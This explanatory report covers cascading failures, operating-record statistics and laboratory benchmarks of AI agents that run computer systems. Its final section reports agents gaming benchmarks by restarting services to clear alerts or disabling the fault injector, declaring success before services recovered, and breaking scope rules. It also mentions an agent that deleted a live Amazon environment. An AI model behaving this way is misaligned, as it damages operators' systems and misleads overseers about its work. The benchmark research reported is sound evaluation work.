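A latent defect is dangerous because it can make c, the load each server can carry, smaller than engineers believe. If each of the ten servers carries 70 and c is 100, the group can lose three. If a hidden defect makes servers seize up at 80, the group can lose only one, and routine measurements won't reveal the change until the load gets that high. Taking 14% of capacity out of service, as happened at Microsoft, raises the load on the remaining servers by about 16%, which in this example is from 70 to 81, just over the hidden limit. Microsoft's actual loads may have been very different.

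Servers are simple to model because software can send any request to any working machine. In a power grid, the physics of the lines determines how electricity redistributes, so researchers need more elaborate models to study cascades, and they run these as simulations.

### Spare capacity and load shedding

The most direct protection is spare capacity. An eleventh server would lower the normal load from 85 to 77, and after two failures the other nine would carry 94 each. This adds 10% to the cost of servers. Spare capacity works only if the machines perform to specification, so operators need to test on the hardware they use in service and at loads above the highest they expect.

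Load shedding means refusing some work so that the rest can continue. After two of the ten servers fail, dropping 90 of the 850 requests leaves 760, or 95 for each of the eight remaining servers. Users lose about 11% of the service instead of all of it. Dropping only 50 would leave each server at its limit of 100, with no margin for a small surge.

Shedding has to begin early, because each further failure increases the amount to drop.

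| Servers still working | Load on each if nothing is dropped | Load to drop to leave 95 on each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 106 | 90 |
| 7 | 121 | 185 |
| 6 | 142 | 280 |
| 5 | 170 | 375 |
| 2 | 425 | 660 |

People can't do these sums and act on them in the seconds a cascade may take, so shedding is usually automatic. Power companies have long used automatic shedding. When demand for electricity exceeds supply, the frequency of the current falls, and relays disconnect some districts at preset frequencies to keep the rest of the grid running.

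Somebody has to decide before an outage what to drop. An email provider could delay newsletters and keep delivering personal messages, but it may not be able to tell which automated emails are safety alarms. A power company has an easier task, because it knows which lines supply hospitals.

The last row of the table also shows why restarting is hard. With two of the ten servers back, the waiting traffic would put 425 requests on each, and both would fail again. Operators have to admit a total of only about 190 requests to the two servers and let in more as other servers return. Microsoft's engineers similarly restored service in batches.

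### Isolated cells

Operators can also limit how far a cascade can spread by dividing a system into cells, which are separate groups of servers that each serve some of the users and never take over one another's traffic. If the ten servers form two cells of five and two servers fail in one cell, the remaining three must carry 142 each, so half the users lose service but the other half are unaffected.

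Small cells need proportionally more spare capacity. In a cell of five, a single failure pushes the other four to 106% of capacity, whereas the undivided group of ten could absorb it. A cell of five must run at 80% or below to survive one failure. Operators are also tempted to let a struggling cell borrow capacity from its neighbours, which helps on most days but allows failures to cascade between cells again.

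Microsoft's regional barriers were meant to function as cells. The outage began at 16:20 UTC, late morning in New York and past one in the morning in Tokyo. If the barriers had held, gateways in Asia would probably have kept running through the night, because they had the defect but not the load to trigger it. They would still have been at risk later. Cells that run identical software are vulnerable to common-cause failure, in which a shared weakness or dependency makes several parts fail together. Keeping one cell on an older version reduces that risk but delays its security fixes.

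### From email to a hotel pool

Organisations relied on email for much more than correspondence. According to a British trade union that Sharma cites, staff taking emergency calls for the National Health Service could not pass on patients' details in the usual way, and a large backlog built up. A court in Manchester sent some juries home early. Some government workers in Japan switched to paper and text messages, a fallback that required no preparation beyond knowing whom to contact.

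The clearest physical harm occurred at Hotel Ling Bao, part of the Phantasialand theme park near Cologne. On Friday 13 November a fault in the pool's automatic dosing system released far too much chlorine. A safety system detected the problem and emailed a warning, but it never reached the staff, who learned that something was wrong when guests in the pool area had trouble breathing. About 40 emergency workers responded. The accident injured 15 guests, most of whom had irritated airways, and four went to hospital.

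The dosing fault that released chlorine at the pool and the email outage were separate failures. German-language coverage tended to conflate them. Marschner (2026) was headlined *15 Verletzte nach Microsoft-Störung im Phantasialand* ("15 injured after Microsoft outage at Phantasialand"), and Rundschau Online's *Warnung per Mail* (2026) attributed the injuries to the outage.

The dosing fault was certainly a cause under the "but for" test, but the outage was a cause only if someone would otherwise have read the email and cleared the pool in time. That seems plausible, but an email to a busy hotel can sit unread for an hour. The park itself said that the outage had stopped the warnings, and it had an interest in directing attention away from its dosing equipment and choice of alarm.

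If an AI system had caused either failure, the guests' safety would still have depended on whether the warning got through and whether something stopped the pump.

### Independent alarms

An alarm should not depend on the system it monitors, or on anything likely to fail at the same time. A warning that a network is down won't arrive if it is sent over that network. The chlorine alarm at Phantasialand was independent of the dosing system, but it relied on a distant company's email gateways, which could fail on any day for reasons unrelated to the pool.

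The usual remedy is a second route, such as a siren beside the pool or a text message over the mobile network. If each route is down 1% of the time and they fail independently, both are down together 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. If both routes depend on the same email provider, as two email addresses there would, they are down together close to 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year.

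Operators also need a way to notice that an alarm has stopped working, because silence can mean either that the pool is safe or that the alarm is broken. One method is to send a routine message every ten minutes and have a device at the reception desk sound a buzzer if two in a row fail to arrive. Such a device would have alerted the hotel on Thursday evening, soon after the outage began and well before Friday's accident. Staff probably knew by then that email was down, but they may not have known that the pool alarm relied on it. *Phantasialand* (Seyfferth, 2026) covers what businesses should check about alarms they send by email.

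If each extra alarm produces false warnings, staff will get used to ignoring them. Somebody also has to test a backup siren regularly, since one left untested for two years may have failed without anyone knowing.

### Local automatic shut-off

Even a perfect alarm is useful only once someone hears it, understands it and reaches the pump. A local automatic shut-off avoids that delay. For example, a chlorine sensor at the pool could operate a switch that cuts power to the dosing pump whenever the reading exceeds a fixed limit. This would work without email, an internet connection or an AI model. Simple mechanisms that override a more complex controller are called guards, and engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that they will work.

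The shut-off should have its own sensor. If it shares one with the dosing controller, and that sensor becomes fouled and reads too low, the controller will overdose and the shut-off will not act.

Physical limits can also help. Raising the chlorine in a 100-cubic-metre pool by 1 milligram per litre takes 100 grams. If the dosing pump draws from a container that holds only 500 grams, it can add at most 5 milligrams per litre before someone refills the container, whatever command it receives. However, staff must refill a small container more often.

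Designers must also decide which state is safe. A hotel can stop dosing its pool and close it, but a town's water plant can't simply stop adding chlorine, because untreated water may carry disease. Its shut-off might have to stop the flow of water as well and let the storage tank supply the town, which protects people only until the tank runs out.

### The ground stop of 13 November

The FAA directs aircraft at high altitude from 22 regional centres. Controllers there depend on a telecommunications network for radar data and radio contact with pilots. The network's contractor is replacing decades-old copper connections with fibre-optic and other modern links, according to L3Harris' *FAA Telecommunications Infrastructure (FTI)*.

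FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress on 1 December how that work led to the ground stop, and NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports the sequence of events. On 21 October an L3Harris technician tried and failed to install new equipment in El Dorado, Arkansas. The contractor tried again on 13 November. An unnoticed fault in the main fibre line kept the new router, which directs traffic between parts of the network, from configuring itself properly. The technician forced the change through, which set off what Bedford called a "firestorm" of signals on a backup copper line. The signals flooded the network.

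At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres. According to the Associated Press's *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), the problem sometimes affected both primary and backup lines. A backup line protects against a cut cable, but much less against a flood of messages that can reach both lines.

The FAA put the flood at roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). That rate, 200 to 250 a second, destabilised the FAA's ageing equipment, though an ordinary web server could handle it.

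The FAA responded by stopping departures from about 3:54 p.m. until 8:15 p.m. More than 3,500 aircraft were already in the air. The stop was in effect load shedding, because it left controllers with fewer planes to manage while their equipment was unreliable. Medical, critical cargo and law enforcement flights had priority and could still depart. Radar and communications never failed completely.

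Most of the harm to passengers therefore came from the ground stop, which was a safety measure. Airlines had diverted at least 827 flights by 7:05 p.m., and the FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations, though it cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. This disruption was still far better than asking controllers to direct full traffic with radar they could not trust. A plan for AI failures in air traffic control would need a similar option and would have to account for the disruption it causes.

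### Where the FAA and L3Harris disagree

The two organisations agree that a flood of messages overwhelmed the network, but differ on what started it. In a statement released the evening before Bedford testified, L3Harris said its investigation had found "an incompatibility between two different types of network routers", which a recent switch of one circuit from copper to fibre had made worse.

| | Bedford, for the FAA | L3Harris |
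|---|---|---|
| Underlying problem | A fault in the fibre line | Two types of router that don't work together |
| What made it worse | A technician forced the installation | A circuit's recent move from copper to fibre |
| Remedy | Fix the network's vulnerability and watch the contractor more closely | Get new software from the router's manufacturer |

Both accounts could be true. The incompatibility may have been a latent defect that the forced installation on a faulty line triggered. Closer supervision would be enough only if a correct installation is safe. If the routers are incompatible, even a careful technician with a sound fibre line might set off another flood.

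The evidence about the cause is mixed. Another router, which L3Harris had installed in Texas a few weeks earlier, also had problems. That suggests a fault in the equipment, unless the flood from Arkansas caused the Texas router's problems. But L3Harris says it has completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control, so if an incompatibility exists, it must cause trouble only under unusual conditions, which might include a fault in the fibre line. The router's maker said its device "functioned as it was configured by the installer", which suggests a problem with the installation.

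Each of these organisations has placed much of the blame elsewhere, although Bedford also said he took full responsibility. The FAA has a further interest because the government was using the outage to support a request for $50 billion to modernise the system. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) describes the bad installation as the preliminary root cause. Investigators could settle most of the disagreement with logs from both sites and a laboratory test that connects the two types of router over sound and faulty lines.

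### Keeping a local fault local

The flood ended and the network stabilised once L3Harris blocked the sites in Arkansas and Texas, which is good evidence that the flood came from one or both of them. The FAA then turned off the function responsible on more than 60 similar routers and stopped installing new ones.

Software could do some of this automatically. Equipment at the edge of each site could cap the number of messages it passes to the rest of the network and discard the excess. The Arkansas site might then have lost its own connection without disturbing centres in other states. The cap has to be high enough to let through the surge in traffic during a real emergency.

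Devices can also wait longer between connection attempts. At the FAA's lower estimate of 200 a second, an hour of flooding produces 720,000 attempts. A router that waits one second after its first failure and doubles the wait each time makes only 12 attempts in an hour. But the wait may by then exceed half an hour, which would delay recovery, so engineers usually cap it. With a one-minute cap, the router makes about 65 attempts. The same method would ease restarts like Microsoft's, provided the waits also vary at random so that millions of devices don't all reconnect in the same second.

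A stopping rule for installers would have been even cheaper. The failed attempt in October and the router's trouble configuring itself in November were both warnings. The rule could require technicians to disconnect the new device after an unexplained failure, restore the old arrangement and find the cause before trying again. An AI agent that installs or configures equipment needs the same rule and should not have permission to override a failed check.

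Finding the source also took time. Duffy told senators on 2 December that the router error and inadequate network monitoring had both contributed to the ground stop, according to Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*. Controllers could see that their data were unreliable, but they couldn't tell from this which of the thousands of sites on the network was responsible. L3Harris has promised to invest in better monitoring.

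## What operating records can and cannot prove

L3Harris defended its router installations by pointing to thousands of similar upgrades that had not disrupted air traffic control. Companies defend AI systems the same way, by counting the hours, miles or tasks completed safely. Simple statistics show that such a record can prove a great deal about everyday failures but usually very little about rare disasters.

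### The rule of three

The formula for a run of software changes also works for hours of operation. If a controller has a small, independent chance λ of failing in each hour, it gets through n hours with probability (1 − λ)ⁿ, which for small λ is very close to e^(−λn). An engineer who has seen n hours without a failure can ask how large λ could be before so clean a record became a surprise. If a surprise means anything with less than a 5% chance, the limit comes where

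e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n hours without failure is about 3/n per hour. The same rule applies to upgrades or miles. If L3Harris had completed 3,000 upgrades without a disruption, the upper bound would have been about one disruption per 1,000 upgrades, so the record would not have ruled out several disruptions in the next few thousand.

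The bound is not an estimate. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the record alone can't show it.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one unit | Time for 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

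The last row is the level that aviation rules set for catastrophic failures on airliners. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft at this level would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

### Shortcuts that don't work

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines the ways an engineer might try to avoid waiting so long. Butler and Finelli worked at NASA, and their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10 billion hours.

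Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years, and a single failure gives a very poor estimate of the failure rate.

Engineers can also fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which removing successive bugs had cut one program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If the fitted trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that remain late in testing very rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

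Redundancy does not prove that a system is highly reliable, because programmers find the same problems hard and their versions of a program can fail together. In a typical design, three teams each write a version, and the system acts on the majority answer. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, two should fail together only about once in several billion hours. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, however, 27 versions of a program each ran on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testers also cannot establish independence for very reliable programs. Butler and Finelli note that if two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would most likely miss it. The same doubt applies to an AI model that checks another model's work, especially if both learned from similar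 data.

Their paper leaves room for an exception when a system rarely receives inputs. If inputs arrive once a month and a tester can run each one in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. A flight controller doesn't qualify because it handles ten or more inputs a second. An emergency shut-off that acts a few times a year comes closer, provided that the test inputs resemble real emergencies.

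Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief (the prior) and updates it as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts with no opinion and sees t₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving a further t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure justify only even odds of surviving the next thousand. An observer who wants even odds of surviving a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must more or less believe the system has those odds before the test begins.

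Software may still be extremely reliable. The American telephone network's switches reportedly met a target of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage on 15 January 1990. The argument is that nobody can demonstrate such reliability in advance just by running the system.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that driverless cars killed people 20% less often than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common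 than deaths, so showing a 20% lower injury rate would take only 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish the cars' safety by test-driving them before putting them on sale.

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, has since driven about that distance with the public on board. Its record is probably the largest published for any AI system that controls heavy machinery. In September 2026, Waymo released results for 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to the end of June, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area.

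| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes, whoever was at fault, from the reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator. The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same areas, weighted toward the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury figure, because the federal government estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

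The serious-injury result amounts to about 3 crashes, where the human rate would have produced 58. A count of three could easily be low by chance, but even a true average of nearly 9, the top of the 95% range for that count, would be 85% below the human benchmark.

Waymo acknowledges most of the comparison's limits. The benchmark leaves out freeways and can't adjust for the time of day, and neither side of the comparison includes much snow. The benchmark also covers all human drivers, including drunk ones, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive person. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

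Waymo also did the analysis itself, though it used published methods and released the underlying data. A second check used insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving new cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The insurer Swiss Re did that work with Waymo, so it is not fully independent either. Still, the two methods agree, and the gap is too large for the known flaws to explain. The record is good evidence that the cars crash less than human drivers in the places and conditions it covers.

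The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. Its 271 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo's headline results count deaths together with serious injuries. The record is also small by aviation standards. At 25 miles an hour, 271 million miles is about 11 million hours. Even if a type of failure had never occurred in that time, the rule of three would exclude only rates above about one in 3.6 million hours, which is nearly 300 times aviation's benchmark of one in a billion.

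### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed. This worked well early in the blackout, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. As evening came and the power stayed off, more cars reached more dark signals, and the cars waited in place because requests for confirmation arrived faster than staff could answer them.

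More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled for at least two minutes during the blackout, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). KQED puts Waymo's remote staff at 70, for about 3,000 cars nationwide. If 1,500 cars requested help at once and each request took a minute, the last car would wait about 21 minutes. Remote help also depends on a connection, and mobile phone networks failed in the blackout, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Some stalled cars blocked other Waymo cars. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observes that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car separately.

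The city's emergency services, like the cars, had trouble reaching Waymo. Dispatchers called its hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. The county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo eventually suspended the service and instructed its cars to pull over and park. Workers had to retrieve more than 60 of them by hand.

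Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right, which is why testing one car at a dark intersection would not have revealed the problem.

Waymo then sent its cars an update that gives them more information about regional power cuts, so they can cross dark intersections more readily. It also changed how its staff respond to outages, trained hotline workers and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. But at a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives would not say how many extra staff it had hired for emergencies, or commit to connecting the cars to the city's "avoid the area" alerts.

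Regulators have mostly responded to the blackout by asking questions. *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reports that the state's Public Utilities Commission questioned Waymo in January. A California law that legislators passed in 2024, before the blackout, gave driverless-car companies until 1 July 2026 to staff a hotline that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds. San Francisco has little power over the cars because state agencies regulate them. In *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025), Koopman said that a company that mishandles a blackout should have to prove it can handle an earthquake.

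### Why more miles would not have helped

The blackout barely affects Waymo's safety record because the record counts crashes, not stalls. Counting stalls would still have made the problem look minor, because 1,500 stalls over 271 million miles average one every 180,000 miles.

A rate per mile treats each event as independent of the others. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 stalls at random for about nine hours a year, then at any given moment one car is stalled on average, and the chance that more than ten are stalled is about one in 100 million. In a second fleet of the same size, the cars never stall on their own, but once a year all 1,000 stop for the same nine hours. Both fleets lose the same number of car-hours and so have the same average record, but only the second can close a city's streets.

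Adding cars doesn't add much evidence about the second kind of event, because all of them go through the same blackout and only the number of blackouts counts. A fleet that had handled five large blackouts without trouble could still, at 95% confidence, fail in up to 45% of them, whether it had ten cars or ten thousand. The same is true of any AI model that many sites share. If 500 water plants use one dosing model for a year, their operation provides 500 plant-years of evidence about faulty sensors but only one year about a bad update from the supplier.

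### Fallback modes

A fallback mode is a way of operating that doesn't depend on the part that has failed. Manual dosing at a water plant qualifies if staff can reach the valves and know the dose. Other systems fall back to a simpler automatic controller, hold their last safe setting or shut down.

A driverless car's usual fallback is to stop and call for help. This is sensible when only one car stops, because a stationary car can't run anyone over, traffic can go around it, and a remote worker is free to answer. When 1,000 cars stop, they block the space traffic would use to get around them, and they all call the same few remote workers.

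Designers therefore need to ask what happens when every unit falls back at once, in other systems as well as cars. For example, an AI system that manages a home battery might disconnect it from the grid when the system can't handle a situation. Nobody would notice the loss of one battery, but if 100,000 batteries supplying 5 kilowatts each disconnect in the same second, the grid loses 500 megawatts, the output of a fair-sized power station.

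Several changes make a mass fallback safer. A car can pull over to the kerb before it stops, which keeps the lane clear. It can carry on without a remote check in situations it handles well, such as a dark intersection on a quiet street, although this gives up some protection against its own mistakes. The operator can also act early, by refusing new trips when requests start to climb and bringing cars in a few at a time. Waymo returned its cars to depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive, but only after many had stalled.

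### Updates weaken the old record

An operating record applies only to the version of the software that produced it. When engineers change the software, they may introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system. By their reasoning, engineers can gain confidence from operation that a fix did no harm only by running the new version for a long time.

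Waymo's mileage covers many software releases. In the four areas counted at both the start and end of the first half of 2026, its total grew by about 92 million miles, or 15 million a month. If a release ran for one month without a serious-injury crash, the 95% upper bound on its rate of such crashes would be 3 ÷ 15, or 0.20 per million miles, barely below the human rate of 0.21. Less serious injuries are common enough to be more useful. A month of driving would produce about 57 injury crashes at the human rate and about 10 at Waymo's usual rate, so a release that was no safer than human drivers could be detected within weeks.

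*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a 2026 paper on automated driving systems, cites a study that found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles. At 271 million miles the reduction is 82%, so it has persisted through years of updates. This record gives some reason to trust how Waymo checks its releases, but it can't rule out a bad release in the future.

If a supplier replaces the language model that an organisation rents, a year of good operating records for the old model is weak evidence about the new one, and the organisation may not know exactly what changed.

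### Incident databases without denominators

Most AI systems have nothing like Waymo's records. Researchers rely instead on collections such as the AI Incident Database, which gathers public reports of harm. They can learn from these what can go wrong, but not how often, because a rate needs a denominator, such as hours of operation or number of commands, and the databases contain only failures. If incidents rose from 25 last year to 50 this year, AI systems might have become twice as dangerous, or people might have used them four times as much while the rate of incidents halved.

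*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) used the mileage that companies report in California to estimate a rate for driverless cars of 1.67 incidents per million miles, or about 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles. The paper warns against relying on this figure. The incidents came from several jurisdictions but the miles came only from California, and some of the incidents were near misses that no human driver would report to the police. The number of incidents rose slightly over time while the rate fell slightly, and chance could explain either trend.

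Even with good data, it is easy to compare rates that count different things. Waymo notes that in 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing a company's rate of crashed vehicles with the national rate of crashes would make an average fleet look about 75% worse than it was.

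Crash rates for cars can be calculated per mile because cars have odometers. To calculate a failure rate for AI agents that change settings or software, operators would have to log every action the agents take, including the uneventful ones. This logging costs little compared with an outage.

### Combining a record with other evidence

Engineers don't have to rely on operating records alone, which is the best reply to these limits. They usually know something about a system before they switch it on. The design may be simple, or they may have a mathematical proof or laboratory results. Simulation can also estimate some rare events much faster than waiting for them. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the operating record, but an ordinary analysis requires a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people could honestly supply one.

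Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and others developed later, requires the engineer to state only one belief, such as a 90% chance that a shut-off contains no dangerous fault. The method then assumes the most pessimistic prior consistent with that belief.

Let θ be the initial confidence that the system is free of faults, and suppose that otherwise it fails at a rate of x per hour. After n hours without failure, the chance that it fails in the next hour is

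(1 − θ) × x × e^(−xn) ÷ [θ + (1 − θ) × e^(−xn)]

The worst case is at roughly x = 1/n, because a fault with a much larger x would almost certainly have caused a failure already, and one with a much smaller x hardly matters. With θ = 0.9, the formula then gives a chance of about 0.04/n. Littlewood and Strigini's earlier formula gives an observer with no prior opinion about 1/n, so 90% initial confidence makes the estimate about 25 times lower for the same record. Bringing the chance of failure in the next hour down to one in a billion therefore takes about 40 million failure-free hours instead of a billion. A thousand identical units could accumulate that in four and a half years. With 99% initial confidence, they would need about five months.

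The argument then depends on whether the 90% is justified. A good track record is one possible basis. Another of Littlewood and Strigini's formulas gives a team whose last n systems all met their target a chance of (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) of succeeding again, which is 92% after ten successes. But that assumes the eleventh system resembles the others, and nobody has a reliable measure of similarity between programs. An update raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The old version's record can support the prior for the new one only as far as engineers can show that the change was small and did not affect the rest of the system.

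The method suits a simple shut-off far better than a large AI model. An engineer might well be 90% sure that a few dozen lines of code contain no dangerous fault, but nobody could be that sure about a language model, or about a driving system that already has crashes on its record. For those systems, the initial belief has to be weaker, perhaps that the failure rate is below some small figure, and the operating record can never support a claim that the rate is lower than that. The calculation also treats hours of running as independent, so it doesn't account for a blackout that stops every unit at once.

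## Laboratory tests of AI agents that run computer systems

Real operations provide evidence about failures only when something goes wrong. In a laboratory, researchers can cause failures themselves and observe how an AI agent responds, repeating the test hundreds of times. The agents they test do the work of site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep online services running and repair them when they break. Kiro was doing this kind of work when it deleted a live environment at Amazon.

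### Building a copy and breaking it

Most of these tests use Kubernetes, widely used software that runs an application as many small services spread across a group of machines. Researchers install a demonstration application, such as a hotel-booking site, and simulate customers using it. Then they introduce a fault, for instance by changing the port (a numbered channel for network messages) on which one service listens, so that other services can't reach it. The agent gets performance measurements, logs, a command line and usually 30 minutes to an hour. When it declares the job done or runs out of time, a program checks the state of the system. Researchers rebuild the system before each attempt so that every agent starts from the same point.

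*AIOpsLab* (2025), a framework from Microsoft Research, divides incident response into four kinds of task: noticing a problem, finding the faulty service, explaining the cause and repairing it. In the version that *AOI* (2026) describes, only 13 of the 86 tasks involve a repair. *ITBench* (Jha, 2025) introduced IBM's benchmark, which has 102 scenarios and also covers security compliance and cloud spending. Agents from early 2025 resolved 11.4% of its site reliability engineering scenarios, but that score is now largely out of date.

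*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports flaws in how two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, scored agents. Exact matching of labels, as in AIOpsLab, often marked correct diagnoses wrong. On ITBench, an agent could pass 8 of 18 repair problems by repeatedly restarting services, which cleared the alert but left the defect in place. On both benchmarks, an agent could also find and disable the program injecting the fault. Several of the SREGym team had worked on the older benchmarks, so they are partly criticizing their own work.

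SREGym has 90 problems and hides the fault injector from the agent. A language model grades each diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions, and a diagnosis needs at least seven yeses to pass. This grader agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 diagnoses. A repair passes only if the fault is gone and the system is healthy again.

In tests with models from early 2026, the best agent, Claude Code, both diagnosed and repaired 60.7% of the problems. That fell to 53.7% when the tests included brief, harmless disturbances like those in any live system, because agents tended to pursue the first anomaly they saw. New kinds of failure, such as hardware faults and failures with several interacting causes, lowered its score more. It scored 28.2% on these, compared with 60.8% on problems taken from the two older benchmarks. In one problem, reads from a disk failed intermittently, but the two agents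 whose runs the paper describes blamed the application and didn't examine the disk.

Agents also repaired between 22% and 62% of the problems they had misdiagnosed, sometimes because a standard remedy worked by chance. On a live system, an engineer who accepted such a repair would be left with the wrong diagnosis if the fault returned.

### The newest scores

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) is a diagnosis-only version of ITBench that uses recorded incidents. An agent scores zero if it misses any true cause. Otherwise, it scores the share of its answers that are correct, so naming the only true cause and one false one earns half marks. The top score was 47% at launch in May, and GPT-5.6 Sol has since reached 56.2% on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. These scores can't be compared with the 11.4% from 2025 because the tasks and scoring are different.

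*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, October 2026) is probably the most demanding test of single repairs. It has 20 tasks on realistic business applications. A repair passes only if the service recovers under continuing traffic, the fix survives a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and the agent has changed nothing outside its permitted scope. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved the best result, 64.3%. Averaged over all settings, Astra scored 59% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54%, a gap too small to rank them with only three attempts per task at each setting.

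Agents carried out every step of the reference repair in 55% of attempts, but only 59% of those attempts passed. In about half of the failures, the agent declared success before the service had recovered, often because the fault had left duplicate records or a backlog that still needed clearing. In most of the others, the agent broke a safety rule, for example by setting a connection limit correctly and then raising it above the allowed maximum. Giving models more time to reason raised average scores only from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while more than doubling the cost.

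Real faults also overlap. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) injected about sixty faults in an hour, with roughly six active at any time, and gave agents a stream of alerts instead of a description of the problem. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, nearly all of it for grouping alerts and finding causes. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. A fixed set of rules with no language model came second, with 33.5. The pace was deliberately extreme, each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes, and the researchers used two fairly cheap models. The result is therefore better evidence of how agents handle overload than of how the best agents perform on an ordinary day.

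### Damage as well as success

An agent can fix a fault and still leave the system worse off. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines collateral damage as changes made during an ordinary task that go beyond what the user authorised. For example, an agent allowed to reschedule one meeting in a series would cause collateral damage if it cancelled the whole series. Most well-known benchmarks don't check for this.

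| Test | When a repair passes | Are unrequested changes counted? |
|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | Every service is running | No |
| ITBench | The alert clears | No |
| SREGym | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | Only if they make the system unhealthy |
| ITBench-AA | Agents diagnose but don't repair | Not possible |
| SRE-Marathon | The fault's symptoms stop before researchers remove it | Yes, as a separate figure |
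| Incident-Arena | The service recovers and the fix lasts | Yes, and they fail the attempt |

The first three rows rely largely on a comparison by Fu and colleagues, who had an interest in showing what other benchmarks lack. However, the scoring rules that Clark and colleagues describe for SREGym are consistent with that comparison.

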